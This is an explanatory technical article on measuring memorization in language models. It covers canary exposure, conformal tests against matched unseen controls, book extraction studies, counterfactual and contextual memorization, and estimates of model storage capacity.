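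### Test questions in another format

The format of a test affects how many copies of its questions in the training data it takes to raise accuracy. For the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA. PopQA asks factual questions that usually need only a short answer, while HellaSwag and PIQA, which covers everyday physical knowledge, are multiple choice. On MATH, where the model has to write out a whole solution, Schaeffer and colleagues needed about 100 copies to produce a large jump in accuracy.

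Accuracy gains from one copy are consistent with membership scores near 0.5, because the accuracy results come from models trained on less data, in which memorization is stronger. The results are also averages, typically over more than 1,000 questions with one copy each, so they can reveal a shift even when it is too small to show whether an individual question was in the training data.

WinoGrande gives the opposite result. Each question is a sentence with a blank and two possible words to fill it, as in "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ was too big". The researchers inserted some questions into the training text as completed sentences and others in multiple-choice form with the answer. Accuracy on the inserted questions rose when the test used the same format as the training text, but was lower than on unseen questions when the test used the other format. For questions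 inserted in multiple-choice form and tested as completed sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies increased.

Someone who tested only the wrong format would find lower accuracy on seen questions than on unseen ones, and might conclude that the models had no memory of the seen ones. The researchers don't establish why accuracy was lower on seen questions, but the result makes sense if the models stored particular strings rather than answers they could use elsewhere.

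WinoGrande's questions also come in pairs with opposite answers. Changing "big" to "small" in the example changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The researchers inserted only one question from each pair, and the models did worse on the other question than on unrelated unseen questions. The two questions share almost all their words, so recalling the memorized one probably favours the wrong answer.

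Two newer test sets failed as measures of memorization for different reasons. In MUNCH, a model has to choose which of two sentences uses a suitable word in a metaphor. The standard models already scored above 96%, so accuracy had little room to rise, but loss could still show whether the models had become more confident.

ELLie tests whether a model can work out words that a sentence leaves unsaid. The standard models scored close to zero, but the models with insertions scored above 50% even on the held-out questions, which had 0 copies. Many questions shared the same first sentence, and the random assignment put related questions into both the inserted and held-out groups, so the held-out questions were no longer an unseen baseline. The researchers concluded that they could not use ELLie to study how training set size affects memorization.

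### Four ways to ask about one person

The biographies allowed the researchers to test one stored fact with several prompts. Each describes a fictional person, giving a nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and random 32-character identifier, always in that order. To test whether the model knew the person's university, for example, Wei and colleagues used four prompts:

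- everything else in the biography, before and after the university
- only the part of the biography before the university
- the person's name and nationality
- the person's name alone

For the first prompt, the model chose among candidate answers by likelihood. For the other prompts, it either chose from candidates or wrote the answer itself. Most facts had 10 candidates, and email addresses had 15.

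With the fullest prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% accurate after 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only a name. Writing the answer was also harder than choosing it from a few candidates, since a written answer has to be more likely than every other possible continuation.

The random identifier shows the difference most clearly. Models could pick the right identifier from a list and write it out when given the rest of the biography. But when the prompt gave only the name, they continued with a generic statement, and the researchers could not recover the identifier. A test that used only this prompt would have missed an identifier the model had stored. The identifier comes last in the biography, so a name followed directly by the identifier is quite unlike the training text.

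The same mismatch affected other facts. When the prompt included only the name and nationality, models became less accurate at writing facts that came later in the biography, except email addresses, which they reproduced well with every prompt. In the paper's sample biography, the address starts with the person's first name, so part of it may be easy to guess. Models found occupations unusually hard to identify from the name and nationality. Their accuracy stayed below 50%, even with enough copies for them to choose most other facts almost perfectly.

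A correct answer isn't always evidence of memorization either. The standard models had never trained on the biographies, but they often inferred a person's nationality from the name. The researchers had chosen names to suit each nationality, so the models could answer from general knowledge.

### Matching chats to people

The chat experiment tested whether a model could connect a username with personal details. The researchers inserted conversations between a chatbot and users with random names, such as FloodBassoon371, into the training data. Each user had a short profile, which the researchers kept out of the training data, and the user's messages hinted at it. For example, one user mentioned hating country music and seeing dancing as a route to fame, and the profile described an amazing dancer who cringes at country music.

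When the researchers gave a model the username and asked it to choose among 10 profiles, accuracy stayed close to chance (10%). When they gave it the profile and asked which of 10 usernames matched, the best accuracy was 34%. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens reached this on chats with 64 copies, using a chat-style prompt.

Both versions test the same association, but they score it differently. To choose a profile, the model compares the likelihoods of 10 different texts, and a profile made of common phrases can score highest whoever the user is. To choose a username, it compares the likelihood of the same profile after 10 different names, so how common the profile's phrases are doesn't affect the choice. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models still did little better than chance at choosing a profile when the scores were adjusted for how likely each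 profile is without the username.

Likelihood alone would have been even more misleading. As the models memorized the chats more strongly, they assigned a lower likelihood to the matching profiles. This may be because they had learned which words followed each username in the chats, and the profiles use different words. The username test still showed that the models had retained some connection between the chats and the profiles.

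### Wording and facts

To test memory for exact wording, the researchers took pairs of sentences with roughly the same meaning and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. They then checked which version each model assigned a higher probability. A model that remembers only the meaning should favour the inserted version half the time. Models began to favour it more often than that after as few as 4 copies. Because the choice was random, differences in difficulty between the sentences could not produce this result on average.

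The researchers also trained models on many different paraphrases of each biography instead of identical copies. When the prompt contained everything except the missing fact, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases chose correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the one trained on identical copies. But with many copies, the paraphrase-trained model did better when given only the person's name. Training on many different sentences about each fact apparently allowed it to retrieve the fact without the original context.

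The model trained on identical copies appears to have memorized more when the prompt closely follows the original biography, but the model trained on paraphrases does when the prompt gives only a name. Model size and answer format also matter, because the researchers could not get the 1-billion-parameter version to write out the facts it had learned from paraphrases.

The same approach failed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Models trained on paraphrased questions scored no better than chance on the originals. They may still have stored information from the paraphrases but been unable to use it in this format, since even the standard 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored only 28%, where guessing gives 25%. MMLU also requires the model to connect a reworded problem with the letter of the correct option, whereas the biographies repeated simple facts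 about named people.

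## Can comparison with unseen text separate recall from fluency?

To tell whether a model has memorized a passage or the passage is simply easy to predict, researchers can run the same test on comparable texts that the model never trained on. This is known as a matched comparison. If the unseen texts often score as well as the passage, the score is not evidence of memorization. It can be very hard to find comparable texts.

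### Ranking a secret among its alternatives

The comparison is simplest when researchers invent the text themselves. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. They had drawn the nine-digit number at random from a billion possibilities. After training, they computed the probability the model gave the sentence with each possible number. The planted number ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs by one digit.

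They turned the rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

Exposure is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of possible secrets that score at least as well as the true one. An exposure of 10 therefore means that about 1 in 1,000 possible secrets score at least as well as the true one. With a billion possible secrets, a true secret ranked first has the maximum exposure of 29.9, and one ranked 1,000th has an exposure of 19.9.

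Exposure is usually above zero even when a model has memorized nothing. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that a random ranking gives a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, and that a quarter of secrets will score 2 or more by chance. The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible secrets (about 13.3 for a four-digit PIN), so exposures for different kinds of secret are not directly comparable.

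A high exposure doesn't mean that the model will output the secret. In the example above, greedy decoding would have failed at the first digit, because the model's top choice was 0. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) measures both exposure and recovery for this reason. Exposure also gives only the secret's rank, not how much more likely it is than the alternatives. When Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing emails, a secret inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. They describe the model as 1,000 times more likely to generate this secret than a random phrase, but the result only means that the secret outranked about 99.9% of the alternatives.

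Some secrets, such as a string of eight random words, have too many alternatives to score. For these, Carlini and colleagues scored a sample of the alternatives and fitted a curve to the results. The curve can give an exposure far higher than the sample could measure directly, but that estimate depends on the curve's shape where there is no data.

### Why the secret has to be random

Choosing the test text at random makes the false-positive rate easy to calculate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. If a model never trained on an identifier, that identifier is equally likely to take any rank among the possible ones, so the chance that it lands in the top 1% is at most 1%. This limit holds for any model, and the news site doesn't need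 to know anything about the training data.

The calculation requires that the identifier was drawn uniformly at random and that publishing it didn't affect the rest of the training data. Ordinary text usually fails both conditions. An author could compare a published book with unpublished drafts, but the final version is probably more polished, which may make it easier to predict.

Even a random choice can fail the second condition. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still give the "Harry Potter" version a higher probability, because it would have seen the name in reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles. They conclude that membership inference on ordinary text can't prove that a commercial model trained on it, because nobody can work out the false-positive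 rate. They accept tests with planted random strings and word-for-word extraction of long passages as proof.

### A p-value from unseen texts

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues apply the ranking idea to ordinary text, using real texts in place of invented alternatives. They call the text under test the candidate. The controls are texts that the model never trained on, chosen by the same rule as the candidate, with the same source, format and length. The researchers score all of them in the same way, for example by suffix probability, and compute:

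p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (number of controls + 1)

Suppose there are 999 controls and 4 of them score at least as high as the candidate. Then p = 5 / 1,000 = 0.005. A researcher who had decided in advance to accept a false-positive rate of 1% would claim that the model memorized the candidate, but one who had chosen 0.1% would not. With 999 controls, p cannot be lower than 0.001, so a threshold below 0.1% needs more controls.

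This is called a conformal test, and its guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that if the candidate was not in the training data, its score should be like another control score and equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. The chance that it lands in the top five is then 5 in 1,000. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, and ties only make the test stricter.

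Exchangeability fails if the candidate is an easier kind of text than the controls, as a legal notice would be among poems.

The p-value is the share of comparable unseen texts we would expect to score at least as well as the candidate. It is not the probability that the candidate was absent from training, which also depends on how many of the tested texts were in the training data.

### Ten tokens and fifty

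Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia. They took 5,000 training passages from entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024, after the training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly.

| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor ÷ training rate |
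|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor on p is the number of controls the model reproduced plus one, divided by the total number of controls plus one. At 10 tokens, the model reproduced 91 of the 5,000 controls, which gives 92 / 5,001 = 1.84%. At 50 tokens it reproduced one, which gives 0.04%, but this figure is too high because that control contained text from before the cutoff.

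The model completed 7.54% of the training passages and completed unseen passages about a quarter as often, so testing only the training passages would overstate memorization. The comparison doesn't show which of the completed training passages were predictable without memorization. With a one-token suffix, a correct answer is almost no evidence of memorization, because the model got 65% of training passages right and 58% of controls.

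The researchers then repeated the test with suffix probabilities, sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. They set the threshold at the fifth-highest control score, for a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. For 10-token suffixes the threshold was 0.95, because the model gave a few unseen continuations a probability close to 1. For 50-token suffixes it was 0.0000089, or about 1 in 112,000.

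Cooper and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate from the share of training passages above the threshold and call the result the calibrated memorization rate. It was 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token suffixes. The longer suffixes produced far fewer exact matches but more evidence of memorization.

Calibration also helps compare models of different sizes. A larger model predicts all text better, so it may complete more training passages without having memorized more of them. Cooper and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the calibrated rate rose from 7.6% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to 9.1% for the 13-billion and 11.4% for the 32-billion. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, it was 3.7% for both larger models. These figures come from sampling over all tokens, with contaminated controls removed.

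The main weakness of the Wikipedia test is that its controls are newer than its candidates, as in WikiMIA. If newer entries are harder to predict, the controls score too low and the threshold is too lenient. The age difference is unlikely to explain why greedy decoding reproduced 37 training passages of 50 tokens and only one control. The threshold of 1 in 112,000 is less reliable than that result because it depends on the five highest-scoring controls. Das and colleagues warn that two sets of texts can be hard to tell apart on average and still differ in their outliers.

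### When the prompt supplies the answer

A matched comparison can also reveal a bad test. Cooper and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from after its training cutoff. The model was copying from the prompt, which could have been mistaken for extraction without the second figure. In their 2020 study of GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues dealt with such cases by using only short prompts. Matched controls make a special rule unnecessary, because copying raises their scores just as much.

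The same problem can arise less obviously. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model has memorized a text if a shorter prompt can make the model produce it. A program searches for such prompts, which often look like gibberish. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B with a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". A 14-token prompt made the model produce the 17-token quotation.

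They then tried a quotation from the basketball player Jalen Brunson, from the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training. A 22-token prompt was enough to produce the 23-token quotation, so it passed the test too. The prompt contained several words from the quotation, including "allowed", "worst" and "possible scenario". Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but passing this test isn't good evidence that it did.

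One control shows that false positives are possible but doesn't measure how common they are. Brunson's quotation passed by only one token, and Cooper and colleagues had loosened the rule for success. In 16 runs, the original program marked 11 prompts as successful that did not reproduce the target under greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues instead required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token, which a 23-token quotation can meet even if the model would produce it in full only 9% of the time.

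Controls matter even more when people want to use the results in court. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper that some current and prospective plaintiffs hoped to cite. That paper reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. The prompts contained detailed summaries of each passage. The researchers generated 100 outputs per passage and counted every run of at least five words that matched any part of the book, after removing runs that overlapped with the prompt.

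Cooper argues that a capable model could produce many five-word matches by chance or by rearranging words from the summary. Running the same procedure on books published after training would show how often this happens, but the paper has no such control. The researchers did test models fine-tuned on synthetic stories instead of real books. They describe the result as near-zero extraction, but GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*.

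We can't treat 19.4% as a false-positive rate either, because the novel was probably in GPT-4o's original training data, so some of the matches may be real recall. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. The dispute is over how much of the 85–90% consists of short matches.

### Four books and their controls

A conformal test estimates how much of a large collection a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues studied single books with what they call a census, which scores every overlapping 50-token suffix in a book. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from its training data and paired each with a book that the same author published after the model's cutoff.

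They set the threshold for each pair in three steps:

1. Score every suffix in the newer book.
2. Look through the highest-scoring passages and remove any that quote older material.
3. Take the highest remaining score and round it up to the next power of ten.

The second step was necessary because new books often quote old ones. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The researchers used Claude to search for the source of each suspicious passage, and a person checked every match before removing it.

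Coverage is the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one suffix above the threshold. The last column uses a threshold 100,000 times higher, which leaves out the weakest evidence.

| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^-21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^-27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
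| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^-24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^-24 | almost none | not reported |

These thresholds are far below the 0.1% used in earlier work on books. A 50-token suffix reaches 10^-21 with a typical probability of 38% per token, whereas reaching 0.1% requires 87%. Unseen prose almost never reaches even 10^-21 over 50 tokens, because a few surprising words make the product of the token probabilities tiny.

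The census has no false-positive rate. Neighbouring suffixes share most of their text, so they are not independent samples, and the threshold is the highest score in one control book. If the two books in a pair were similar in length and difficulty and a model had trained on neither, each would have about an even chance of containing the highest-scoring passage. A few passages above the threshold are therefore weak evidence of memorization, and *Killer Instinct* had only one. Coverage of 31% or more is stronger evidence.

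Matching by author doesn't remove every difference between the books. *The Da Vinci Code* came out in 2003 and *The Secret of Secrets* in 2025, so the training data probably included many summaries, reviews and discussions of the older book. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this problem with Harry Potter. A control from the same series helps account for knowledge of shared characters, but not of the older book's plot. Knowledge of the plot could lift some passages just over the threshold, but is a much less plausible explanation for passages that score many orders of magnitude above it.

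### Memorized but out of reach

A passage can clear the threshold and still be practically impossible to generate. If its probability is 10^-21, a model would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of generating it at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that a text should count as extractably memorized only if its score clears the threshold set by matched controls and the model is very likely to generate it within a realistic number of attempts. In their example, a 95% chance of generating the text within 100,000 attempts requires a probability of about 1 in 33,000 on each attempt.

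For *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the text meets the first condition and 12.3% meets both. More than half of the novel is therefore memorized by this standard but cannot practically be extracted by ordinary sampling. The 100,000 attempts apply to each passage separately, and each prompt is the true text just before the passage, so someone using this procedure would already need a copy of the book.

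Allowing up to five edits per suffix raises the extractable share to 18.7% but lowers the total memorized share to 51.5%. The fall is an artefact of the method, which gives only a lower bound on the probability of near-copies and misses much of that probability when it is very small.

The extractable share also depends on how the model generates text. Beam search, using about as much compute as 20 samples per passage, recovered exact text covering 10.4% of the novel. This included passages, covering 1.8% of the novel, that random sampling would probably not produce in 100,000 attempts. A passage with a low sampling probability can therefore still be extractable.

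### Contaminated controls

Controls are only useful if the model never trained on them, and choosing text dated after the training cutoff doesn't ensure this. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained older text, and ten of these were among the highest-scoring controls. When the threshold was the highest control score, the strictest possible setting, removing the 12 raised the calibrated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

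Contamination of this kind makes the test too strict, since a memorized control raises the threshold for every candidate. Controls that are poorly matched to the candidates can instead be too hard to predict, which sets the threshold too low. Near-copies in the supposedly unseen set also complicate a dispute over whether models can complete texts that researchers removed from the training data.

In the book census, the researchers removed quotations from the control books but left them in the books under test. This is reasonable for testing whether the model memorized the words on the page, but coverage then includes quotations the model may have learned elsewhere, as with Phi 4 and the Coates essays.

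The cutoff date of a commercial model may be uncertain. Zhang and colleagues note that developers sometimes update a model without changing its official cutoff date, and that OpenAI has acknowledged using some later data. A developer may also have collected a particular source long before the cutoff. Texts from that source dated just before the cutoff may then be absent from the training data too, in which case comparing them with texts from just after it would not detect memorization.

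### Authors with no new books

The existing Sherlock Holmes stories have no close control because Arthur Conan Doyle will not write a new, unseen one. Cooper and colleagues suggest using other unseen mysteries or general English prose instead, and stating that the comparison is looser. They also suggest taking the strictest threshold from several control books, which was 10^-21 among their four pairs.

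A strict threshold helps, but it can't fully make up for a poor match between the seen and unseen texts. Modern mysteries may be harder or easier to predict than Victorian ones for reasons unrelated to memorization.

Books from the same period can still be a poor match for each other. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership inference on language models, examined books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright works. The members and non-members were originally published in the same period, but the library put the non-members online later. A word classifier told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.97, and still reached 0.89 after the researchers cut the first and last 10% of each book to remove standard library text. The later additions had less old formatting and fewer racial slurs.

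### Testing many texts at once

A false-positive rate of 0.1% applies to each text, so someone who tests 5,000 texts that the model never saw should expect about five false positives.

One remedy is to make each test stricter. To keep the chance of any false claim below 5% across 5,000 texts, each test would need a false-positive rate of 0.001%, which requires about 100,000 controls. With the 5,000 controls in the Wikipedia experiment, this method can cover at most 250 texts.

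A less demanding goal is to limit the expected share of claims that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values from lowest to highest and finding the largest position r at which:

p-value at position r ≤ r × target share / number of texts

The procedure then classes the first r texts as memorized. Suppose that 100 of 5,000 texts have p-values of 0.001 or less, and that the target share of false claims is 5%. The limit at position 100 is 100 × 0.05 / 5,000 = 0.001, so the researcher can claim that the model memorized at least those 100 texts, and expect at most about five of those claims to be false. The guarantee requires that the unseen texts be independent of one another and of the controls, and that scores have no ties or that ties be broken at random. Overlapping passages from one book would not be independent. Cooper and colleagues discuss the procedure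 but did not use it. Their main results rely on scores with many ties, and they were mostly interested in claims about one text at a time.

Testing every text against the same controls creates another uncertainty. The stated false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls that the researchers could have drawn, and the rate for their particular set may be higher. For 5,000 controls and a stated rate of 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues calculate that the true rate exceeds 0.1% for 44% of possible sets. It is at most 0.18% for 95% of them, so the error is usually small.

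### False positives only

The conformal test limits how often researchers claim memorization of an unseen text, but not how often they miss a memorized one. All 5,000 Wikipedia candidates were in OLMo 2's training data, but fewer than 3% of their 50-token suffixes met the 0.1% threshold. The other suffixes may have had no lasting effect on the model, or an effect that this prompt and score didn't detect. *Killer Instinct* was also in Llama's training data, and its near-zero coverage doesn't show that the model stored nothing from it.

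## What would the model have written without seeing the text?

Matched controls show how well a model predicts other texts that it never trained on. A more direct test is to train the model again without the text and compare the two models. The text then serves as its own control, so the researcher doesn't have to find comparable texts. But the researcher needs the training data and a lot of computing power, and has to decide whether to leave out one document, every exact copy of the text, or every near-copy as well.

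### Training with and without a text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define a text's counterfactual memorization as a difference between two averages:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

They measure performance as accuracy per token, which is the share of positions where the model ranks the true token first, given the true text before it. Here are some invented averages for the three texts from the first section and for a page of garbled characters:

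| Text | Accuracy when trained with it | Accuracy when trained without it | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order reference | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Oscar Wilde quotation | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Counting sequence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Garbled page | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The quotation scores close to zero because removing one page leaves thousands of others that quote it. The garbled page also scores low, because the models could hardly learn it even when it was in their data.

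Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the same dataset. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300 others, so the same 400 models can score every document. The resulting rankings were already fairly stable with 96 models. Training just one model with a text and one without would require a new pair for every text, and chance differences between the two training runs would swamp the effect of a single document.

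The experiments used three datasets of about 2 million documents each, one of news, one of web pages and one of Wikipedia articles. The models had about 112 million parameters and trained for 60 passes over their data, far more than is usual for a large language model. On average, accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points higher on training documents than on unseen ones.

Unusual text scored highest. A news agency report in capital letters scored 0.65 and a recipe scored 0.58. A report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. Two automated notices about stock options scored about 0.04, and they differed mainly in the company and the prices.

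These scores are averaged over many training runs, so they describe a training procedure and a dataset. A particular model may have memorized a text more or less than the text's score suggests. Accuracy also doesn't change when the probabilities shift but the same token stays ranked first.

### Why repeated text can score low

In suffix tests, models usually reproduce heavily repeated text more often, but counterfactual memorization scores tend to be lower for such text. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of near-copies, among the roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-copy in the dataset.

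The design of the experiment explains much of this. Suppose a document has 10 near-copies, each with a 25% chance of being in any model's training data. The chance that a model saw none of them is 0.75^10, or about 6%, so about 94% of the models that "never saw" the document trained on at least one near-copy. On average, the experiment compares models trained on 3.5 versions of the text with models trained on 2.5.

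A low score therefore has at least three possible explanations: the text is easy to predict, it is too hard to learn, or other documents contain the same wording. In the last case the model may be able to recite the whole text.

Zhang and colleagues also use the same models to measure how much one document affects predictions on another, which they call counterfactual influence. The calculation is the same, except that they measure performance on the second document. One news report about Pope Benedict had a memorization score of 0.17 and an influence of 0.12 on a nearly identical report from another website. A report about a turkey recall scored 0.21, but its influence on another site's differently worded report of the same recall was only 0.04. Most of the benefit from the Pope Benedict report carried over to the near-copy, so removing either report alone would understate what the model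 had learned from the two together.

### The best loss without the text

When a model trains on the same data many times, its loss on an unseen text usually falls at first and then rises, as the model begins to overfit the texts it does see. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, which they revised in October 2026, argue that the fair baseline is the lowest point of that curve. They call the result contextual memorization:

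contextual score = (lowest loss without the text − current loss with the text) / lowest loss without the text

The score is zero until the model does better on the text than it ever would have done without it. For comparison, they calculate a counterfactual score from losses at the same epoch, meaning after the same number of passes through the data. An invented example shows the difference:

| Epoch | Loss without the text | Loss with the text | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
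|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

At epoch 2, training on the text has already lowered the model's loss on it, but the model would have reached an even lower loss one epoch later without the text. At epoch 4, part of the counterfactual score comes from the rising loss of the model trained without the text. The contextual score can never exceed the counterfactual score, because it uses the lowest loss on that model's curve, which can't be higher than the loss at any particular epoch.

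The distinction matters most when a model makes many passes through its data. In a single pass, loss on unseen text usually keeps falling until near the end, so the two scores would probably be close at that point.

An exact calculation requires a separate training run for every text, with the loss recorded throughout. Ghosh and colleagues mostly avoid this by working with artificial languages, where they know how often the grammar generates each string. Instead of training a model without a given string, they use the loss on an unseen string that the grammar generates equally often. The approximation error was small in their languages, but they acknowledge that equally frequent strings can differ in difficulty. For ordinary prose, this method again raises the problem of finding a comparable unseen text.

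Their experiments show that a fixed loss threshold can be misleading. They trained Mistral 7B on three strings of different frequency. Under the simple test, a string counted as memorized once its loss fell below 0.2. The most frequent string crossed this threshold first, at epoch 6, and the rarest last, at epoch 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures gave the opposite order, because the model could already predict much of the frequent string from others built by the same rules.

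The threshold also failed across languages. In a language with highly varied strings, it counted no training strings as memorized at the epoch where the model predicted unseen strings best, while the other two measures counted nearly all of them. In a more repetitive language, the threshold counted nearly all the strings as memorized, while the other measures counted only some.

### Suffixes that are likely after any prefix

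Both of these measures need retrained models. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose one that needs only the finished model and a sample of its training data. A suffix counts as memorized if it passes two tests:

P(suffix | its own prefix) > m

P(suffix | its own prefix) / average P(suffix | unrelated prefixes) > n

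The first is an ordinary suffix test, and the second measures whether the prefix made a difference. "United States of America" is fairly likely after many prefixes, so its ratio is low. To estimate the average, Tiwari and colleagues score each suffix after 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data. This takes far less computation than retraining, but the sample could miss rare prefixes that make the suffix likely, which would make the ratio too high.

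The method's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization on 50 prefix-suffix pairs from Wikipedia, which was measured by retraining a small GPT-2 model without each pair. This is weaker support for the method than it looks, because both scores subtract a baseline from the same quantity, the log probability of the suffix under the original model. Even if that quantity and the two different baselines were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would be 0.5.

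They then applied the method to Llama and OPT models. Between 55% and 90% of the suffixes that passed the first test failed the second. Four-token names, many of them names of well-known people and places, failed most often. More surprisingly, about 40% of suffixes failed in a set of passages that each occur only once in the training data. This may be because only the combination of prefix and suffix has to be unique, so a standard licence, for example, can follow a file name that appears nowhere else.

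The second test corrects for suffixes that are common everywhere but not for suffixes that are predictable from their own prefix, which is a serious gap. For example, "5, 6, 7, 8" is very likely after "1, 2, 3, 4" and very unlikely after the opening of a random news story, so its ratio is high even though the model only needs to count to predict it.

The choice of n could compensate for this. For each model, Tiwari and colleagues set n to the average ratio for a group of sequences known to be easy to predict. But a few large ratios can dominate an average. The mean of 3, 5 and 4,000, for example, is 1,336. Whether the counting sequence passes could therefore depend on which easy sequences the researchers chose. They also note that the threshold, unlike the conformal test, doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

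### Dividing what a model knows into two parts

The formula for memorized bits in the first section comes from a broader definition by Morris and colleagues. They divide the information that a model holds about a text into unintended memorization, which is specific to the training data, and generalization, which is knowledge of how such texts work in general:

total information = unintended memorization + generalization

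One way to measure the information a model holds about a text is by compression. A text that the model predicts well needs fewer bits to encode, and the number of bits is close to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives the text. Suppose a passage takes 500 bits to encode without any model, 200 with a reference model, and 150 with the model under study. The model under study saves 350 bits, which is the information it holds about the passage. Of these, 300 count as generalization because the reference model saves them too, and the other 50 count as unintended memorization.

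Morris and colleagues measured capacity using random sequences, which remove the need for a reference model. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. As the researchers added sequences, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 complete sequences.

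Their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter is an average over small models of various shapes, with individual results from about 2.9 to 4.2. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the parameters that store the most. They also come from a setting where the model can only store its data, so they don't measure how much ordinary text a model stores.

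For ordinary text, the result depends on the reference model, as with the Wilde quotation. Morris and colleagues used a reference model trained on a larger dataset that included the smaller model's training texts, so they may have underestimated unintended memorization.

### The same texts under different tests

These definitions can give very different results for a text that a model completes perfectly. The table shows what we would expect for the three texts from the first section, if researchers removed one page at a time for the second and third tests:

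| Test | Counting sequence | Wilde quotation | Order reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact suffix match | pass | pass | pass |
| Counterfactual memorization | near zero | near zero | high |
| Contextual memorization | near zero | near zero | high |
| Prior-aware ratio | high | high | high |
| Unintended memorization | near zero | depends on the reference model | about 100 bits |

Morris and colleagues found a similar conflict in real web text. They carefully removed duplicates, then gave models the first 32 tokens of 64-token passages. Models trained on very small sets completed every training passage. As the sets grew, the completion rate fell until it almost equalled the rate for unseen passages. The researchers conclude that all the remaining completions came from generalization.

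That is a reasonable reading of the average, but it doesn't show whether any particular passage was memorized. If the rate on 10,000 unseen passages were 1%, its standard error would be 0.1 percentage points, or 10 passages, so the comparison could miss a few memorized ones. The result also may not hold for training data with duplicates.

Ghosh and colleagues took 10,000 strings that Pythia 1B had reproduced from its training data and gave the same prompts to OLMo 1B, which had trained on a different dataset. OLMo predicted at least 90% of the tokens correctly in 52.4% of the strings, and the researchers conclude that most of the strings are predictable from context. Under their stricter rule, which requires OLMo to be at least as accurate as Pythia, the share is 38.5%.

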